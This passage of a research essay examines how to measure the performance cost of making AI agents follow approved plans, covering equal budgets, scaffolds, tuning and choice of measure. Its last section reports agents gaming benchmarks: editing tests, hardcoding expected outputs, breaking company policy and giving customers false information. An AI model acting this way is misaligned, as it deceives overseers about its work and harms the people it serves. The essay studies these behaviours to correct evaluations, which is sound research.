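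### Equal budgets

An agent with more attempts, tokens or turns usually does better, whether or not it has a plan. Oota and colleagues measured how large this effect can be with their four planning patterns. They counted a task as solved if at least one pattern solved it, which gives the score of an imaginary selector that always picks the right pattern. This score was 3 to 24 points higher than the best single pattern's, which seems to show that different tasks need different kinds of plan.

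But the imaginary selector had at least four chances at every task. When Oota and colleagues ran the best single pattern three times and counted a task as solved if any run succeeded, the selector's advantage almost disappeared. The two scores were within 2.7 points in all ten combinations of model and benchmark, and the repeated pattern was ahead or level in six.

The control wasn't perfectly matched either. One try of the search pattern runs about 3.35 candidate plans on average, so three tries take about ten runs, while trying all four patterns once takes about six. The comparison is fairest in the four cases where another pattern was best. The repeated pattern had only three runs in those cases and still came within 2.7 points.

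Counting a task as solved if any run succeeds also assumes that someone can recognise the successful run. On WebArena, DeepSeek-V4 without a plan solved 45.5% of tasks in one run, and at least one of three runs succeeded on 59.4%. But when a judge model chose among the three, the score was 45.2%, so the extra runs did not improve it. On ALFWorld, the same judge raised Qwen's score from 53.5% to 66.4%, where perfect selection would have given 75.8%. A free agent should get the same number of attempts as the plan-bound agent and the same method for choosing among them.

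Exact equality is often impossible, since two agents may use the same number of turns but different numbers of tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi uses a rule that needs only an inequality. To show that a system has an advantage, one must beat a baseline that used at least as many resources. To rule out an advantage, it is enough to find a baseline that used no more and did at least as well. Applied to plans:

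- If the free agent does better with no more resources than the bound one, the bound arrangement has lowered performance.
- If the bound agent does better with no more resources than the free one, the arrangement has raised performance.
- If the agent that does better also used more, the comparison doesn't settle the question.

Thangarajah and colleagues found a 15-point gain with a better planner, but the runs with a plan had extra turns, so under this rule it is undecided whether that is a gain over acting freely. The rule doesn't account for chance, so even a well-matched comparison needs enough runs.

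### What comparisons with agent teams can tell us

Researchers have studied budgets more thoroughly for teams of agents than for plans. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi re-examined nine published studies of such teams. Five of them compared the team with both a model answering once and a stronger baseline that combined several independent answers, usually by majority vote, which gave 318 pairs of comparisons. The team beat the single answer in 123 pairs, but in 53 of those it did not beat the stronger baseline.

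For example, in Choi and colleagues (2025), a single answer was right 67.0% of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5%, and a vote among five independent answers 74.7%. The debate did better than a single answer but worse than asking the model five times and taking a vote.

The 53 lost wins are less dramatic than they sound because, by Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's estimate, only about 15 of them were originally large enough to distinguish from chance. Six of the nine studies were also sceptical audits, so the sample may make teams look worse than the wider literature would.

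*Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (Tran and Kiela, 2026) compares single models with teams on questions that require combining several facts. Both got the same number of thinking tokens, the tokens a model uses to reason before it answers. In one team design, which resembles a planner and executor, a planner splits the question into ordered steps, a series of workers carries them out, and a final model combines the results. The single model was the best system, or statistically tied with the best, at every budget except the smallest, 100 tokens, which was too few for any system to reason usefully.

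They also offer a theoretical reason. Let Y be the correct answer, C everything a single agent can read, and M a message written from C. Then

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I measures how much one quantity reveals about another. Summarising the evidence can't add information about the answer. A plan is also such a message, so an ideal executor that can read everything the planner read gains no information from it. Real models often overlook things in long or noisy contexts, and Tran and Kiela expect well-organised messages to help in those cases. The inequality also doesn't apply if the planner saw something that the executor can't see.

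In *At Equal Inference Cost*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) compared a team of planner, executor and critic with a single agent on ALFWorld. All roles used the same small model, and an automatic procedure improved the prompts of both systems with the same total number of model calls. The team solved 76.9% of the 134 tasks and the single agent 75.4%, a difference of two tasks. The title is a little misleading, because the number of calls was equal only during prompt tuning. In the final test, the team made 1.8 times as many calls per task as the single agent.

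None of these experiments required an executor to follow an approved plan. Dylan and colleagues' planner only suggested subgoals from time to time, and its tuned prompt ended up empty, so the result is almost no evidence about good plans. The experiments do show that an unequal budget can create a difference of several points, which is as large as many reported effects of plans. They also give no reason to expect that separating planning from acting will by itself raise success.

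### Whether planning and approval time should count

Planning time affects the total cost but not the adherence cost, because both runs used to measure the adherence cost start from the same finished plan. Suppose planning takes 40 turns and acting takes up to 100, and the bound agent succeeds on 52% of tasks. A free agent succeeds on 50% with 100 turns and on 54% with 140. The total cost is −2 percentage points if planning turns are left out of the budget and +2 if they are included.

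The full planning budget should normally count toward a run's total, since somebody pays for it. But if the same approved plan is used for many tasks, such as 50 monthly reports, only a fiftieth of that budget should count toward each run.

Approving a plan takes a person's time, which can't sensibly be converted into tokens. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi keeps six resources separate (thinking tokens, total tokens, money, time, number of independent samples, and uses of outside tools) and compares them one at a time. Studies of approved plans could add minutes of human attention as a seventh. They should also measure these minutes for the free agent, because someone may have to watch it or check its work more carefully afterwards. For example, ten minutes spent approving a plan could save fifteen minutes of checking.

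Waiting time is separate from the approver's attention. If an approver takes three hours to answer but spends only five minutes reading, the delay may not matter for a code repair with no deadline. For a flight booking, prices may have changed by then and the plan may be out of date, which would lower the bound run's success even if the plan had no faults when it was written.

### Familiar scaffolds

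A model can also do badly because it wasn't trained with the scaffold it is tested in. Thangarajah and colleagues tested four models that other groups had fine-tuned to repair software. One, Nebius-SWE-Rebench-30B, solved 49.7% of issues in OpenHands, the scaffold that produced its training data, but 20.4% in mini-swe-agent, a minimal scaffold. Another, SWE-Lego-Qwen3-32B, fell from 52.6% in OpenHands to 8.4% in OpenCode, mostly because OpenCode couldn't read the format of its tool calls.

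This can affect either arm of a comparison. SWE-Lego solved 44.2% of issues in Claude Code without a plan. If a researcher ran this model freely in OpenHands and bound it to a plan in Claude Code, binding would appear to lower success by 8.4 points even if it had no effect. If the researcher ran it freely in OpenCode instead, binding would appear to raise success by almost 36 points.

Using one scaffold for both arms removes the most serious part of the problem, but the scaffold may still suit one arm better than the other. Qwen3-Coder-30B gained 5.4 points from writing its own plan in Claude Code, which has a built-in planning phase, but only 1.4 in OpenCode and 1.8 in mini-swe-agent. Training can also change the result. After Thangarajah and colleagues trained this model only on examples of planning, it solved 53.8% of issues without a plan and 53.2% with its own. When the training also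 included carrying out the plans, its own plan still helped. A study of adherence would be more convincing if it measured the difference between the free and bound runs inside two or three scaffolds and reported which ones the model was trained in.

### Equal tuning effort

Researchers usually spend more time on the system they propose than on the baseline, which can exaggerate the system's advantage. In an experiment by Dylan and colleagues, improving the single agent's prompt raised its success rate by 9.7 points, from 65.7% to 75.4%. If they had tuned only the team, they would have measured an advantage of 11.2 points, even though a better prompt could give the single agent nearly all of that gain.

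Equal tuning effort means that both arms get the same amount of the researchers' time, the same number of trial runs on the same practice tasks, and the same chances to revise the prompt. The practice tasks shouldn't appear in the final test. Tuning might add an instruction for the free executor to reproduce the bug before editing anything, while for the bound executor it might improve the wording of the rule or the format and level of detail of the plans.

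An equal tuning budget can still be unfair to the more complicated arm, because it has more parts to tune. In the study by Dylan and colleagues, the team of agents had three prompts to improve with the same number of calls that the single agent used for one. The researchers therefore ran a second comparison in which the team got two to three times as much computation, and both systems scored 73.9%. Studies of plans could similarly report scores after several amounts of tuning. If the gap between the free and bound agents keeps shrinking as tuning continues, its size at any one point depends more on the amount of tuning than on the effect of plans.

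### Comparing the cost across executors

A stronger executor solves more tasks without a plan, so the same plan can reduce the number it solves by more. Whether it is also *more affected* by being bound to the plan depends on the measure. The next table shows invented results for three executors on 100 tasks each.

| Executor | Solved when free | Solved when bound | Solved only when free | Solved only when bound | Loss in points | Bound successes as a share of free ones | Free successes lost when bound |
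|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 20 | 14 | 8 | 2 | 6 | 70% | 40% |
| Medium | 50 | 40 | 25 | 15 | 10 | 80% | 50% |
| Strong | 90 | 75 | 18 | 3 | 15 | 83% | 20% |

The strong executor's success rate falls by the most percentage points. The weak executor loses the largest fraction of its success rate, keeping only 70% of it. The medium executor loses the largest share of the specific tasks it could solve when acting freely, although it makes up for much of that by solving other tasks.

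Someone who runs thousands of tasks and wants to know how many more will fail should use the difference in percentage points. The ratio is better for measuring what proportion of an executor's usefulness remains. The share of free successes lost matters when people rely on an agent for specific jobs, but measuring it takes several runs per task, because even runs with identical setups succeed on different tasks.

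Ceiling effects complicate all three. An executor that falls from 98% to 96% success and one that falls from 50% to 48% both lose 2 points, but failures double for the first and rise by only 4% for the second. Studies should report both success rates for every executor so that readers can calculate the measure they need.

The choice of measure can change a paper's conclusion. Thangarajah and colleagues write that scores varied less between scaffolds for the original models than for the fine-tuned ones. This is true in percentage points, but not always when each model's worst score is divided by its best. The original Qwen3-32B fell from 29.0% in its best scaffold to 8.0% in its worst, keeping 28% of its best score. Two of the three models fine-tuned from it kept 31% and 49%, so by this ratio they were less sensitive to the scaffold than the original.

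Oota and colleagues' results show that binding models to a plan can change their ranking. The table gives each model's change in success, in points, from no plan to the predefined program, which supplies the steps of a fixed plan. Bold marks the model that did best without a plan.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek-V4 | Qwen3.6 | Gemma-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld | +11.6 | **+1.5** | +40.3 |
| Mind2Web | **−1.0** | −0.6 | +9.6 |
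| SWE-bench | **−1.2** | +12.4 | +12.0 |
| WebArena | **−8.3** | +3.2 | −2.8 |

On every benchmark, the model that did best without a plan gained the least or lost the most under the predefined program. On Mind2Web, DeepSeek-V4 led without a plan, at 5.8%, but under the program it scored 4.8% and Gemma scored 14.7%. A company that chose its model by performance without a plan would have picked the wrong one for running the program. On ALFWorld, the program shrank the gap between the best and worst models from 42 points to 4. But the program changed more than how strictly the models had to follow a plan, so these figures measure the effect of the whole setup, not the performance cost of plan adherence.

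Plans can appear to help weak models and hold back strong ones even if ability makes no difference. The gain is the score with a plan minus the baseline score, so plotting it against the baseline produces a downward slope. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Pay When Agents Serve Users?* (Yang and Shi, 2026) describes this problem in testing similar rules for teams. Kim and colleagues (2026) proposed one such rule, that teams help when a single agent succeeds on less than about 45% of tasks and hurt when it succeeds on more.

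Suppose many executors all have a true success rate of 50% when free and 45% when bound. In a test of 100 tasks, one gets lucky and scores 55% when free, while another gets unlucky and scores 45%. If both score 45% when bound, the first appears to lose 10 points and the second none. The executor that looks stronger therefore appears to lose more from being bound, even though the two have the same true success rates.

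Yang and Shi avoided this by measuring each model's ability on different kinds of task from those used to measure the gain. They tested six models in simulated customer service, using a team in which an orchestrator gave orders to an agent that controlled the database. The estimated gain fell as ability increased, but the result was inconclusive because the interval was wide enough to include a steep fall or a rise. A study of plans that removed luck in the same way would probably need many more than three models to show a trend.

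Their team shared one limit on output tokens, set according to the single agent's use, and did 28 points worse than the single agent on average. On two combinations of model and task where the rule predicted a benefit, removing the limit brought the team level with the single agent at best, at 5.5 times the single agent's typical token use. But the orchestrator never saw the descriptions of the database tools, and about three quarters of its orders to change the database weren't carried out exactly as written. The experiment therefore doesn't test what happens when an executor faithfully follows sound orders.

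### Successes by forbidden means

A benchmark usually checks only the end result, so a free executor may pass by doing something that no approver would allow. For example, a coding agent can edit the test it is supposed to pass, or write code that returns the expected answer only for the inputs in the test. If the bound agent can't do this, it loses points, but that loss isn't a drawback of following the plan.

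Suppose a free executor passes 70 of 100 tasks, 12 by forbidden means, and a bound executor passes 60, 2 by forbidden means. Plan adherence appears to lower the pass rate by 10 percentage points. If only legitimate passes count, both executors pass 58 tasks and the difference is zero.

That correction may go too far, because an agent that cheated might have found an honest solution if it had kept trying. If the free executor could have honestly solved 5 of the 12 tasks it cheated on, and the bound executor 1 of its 2, the fair comparison is 63 against 59, a gap of 4 points. The only way to find out is to make cheating impossible, for example by denying the agents access to the tests, and run both arms again.

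Several studies from 2026 suggest that cheating is common enough to matter. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly every coding model tested tried to obtain the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (2026) used programming problems in which one visible test expects a wrong value. Every correct solution fails that test, so an agent that passes every visible test must have broken the rule against bypassing tests. Running the free and bound executors on problems like these would show whether one cheats more often.

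Agents also break rules outside coding. *Beyond Task Completion* (Cao, Driouich and Thomas, 2026) examined successful runs on τ-bench, which simulates customer service for a shop and an airline. Depending on the model and the type of service, 27% to 78% of the reported successes involved a violation, such as breaking company policy or giving the customer false information. Excluding these runs changed the ranking of the models. The figures depend on another model's judgement of what counts as a violation, and Cao and colleagues also found contradictions in the benchmark.

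Some violations are minor. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) reports that 48 of 58 perfect-scoring runs by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, now an old model, broke at least one procedural rule, but one of the violations was doing a sum without the required calculator tool. A study that excluded all 48 runs would treat doing a correct sum without the calculator the same way as issuing an unauthorised refund.

Grading every run twice is a good way to check whether cheating inflates the free-acting baseline. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) scores each program with an ordinary evaluator that agents can fool and a strict one that they never train against. A study of plans could report the performance gap between free-acting and plan-following agents under both evaluators. If the two gaps are close, cheating doesn't explain the result.

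The strict grader has to take its rules from the task, not the plan. In the two-module example, the approved plan is "repair A", and the perfect log reader repairs B whenever the logs point to B. If the grader rejected every repair that the plan didn't mention, the free executor's score would fall from 100% to 60%, and the 40-point adherence cost would disappear by definition. Repairing B is a legitimate success that the plan ruled out, and the adherence cost should measure the loss of such successes.

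Some cases are harder to classify because the approver may have deliberately removed a step, such as emailing the customer, that seemed too risky. A free agent that sends the email and completes the task succeeds by the benchmark's standard but not by the approver's. Researchers could ask approvers to mark such prohibitions when they approve the plan, before any agent starts work, and then apply them to both arms in the strict score.
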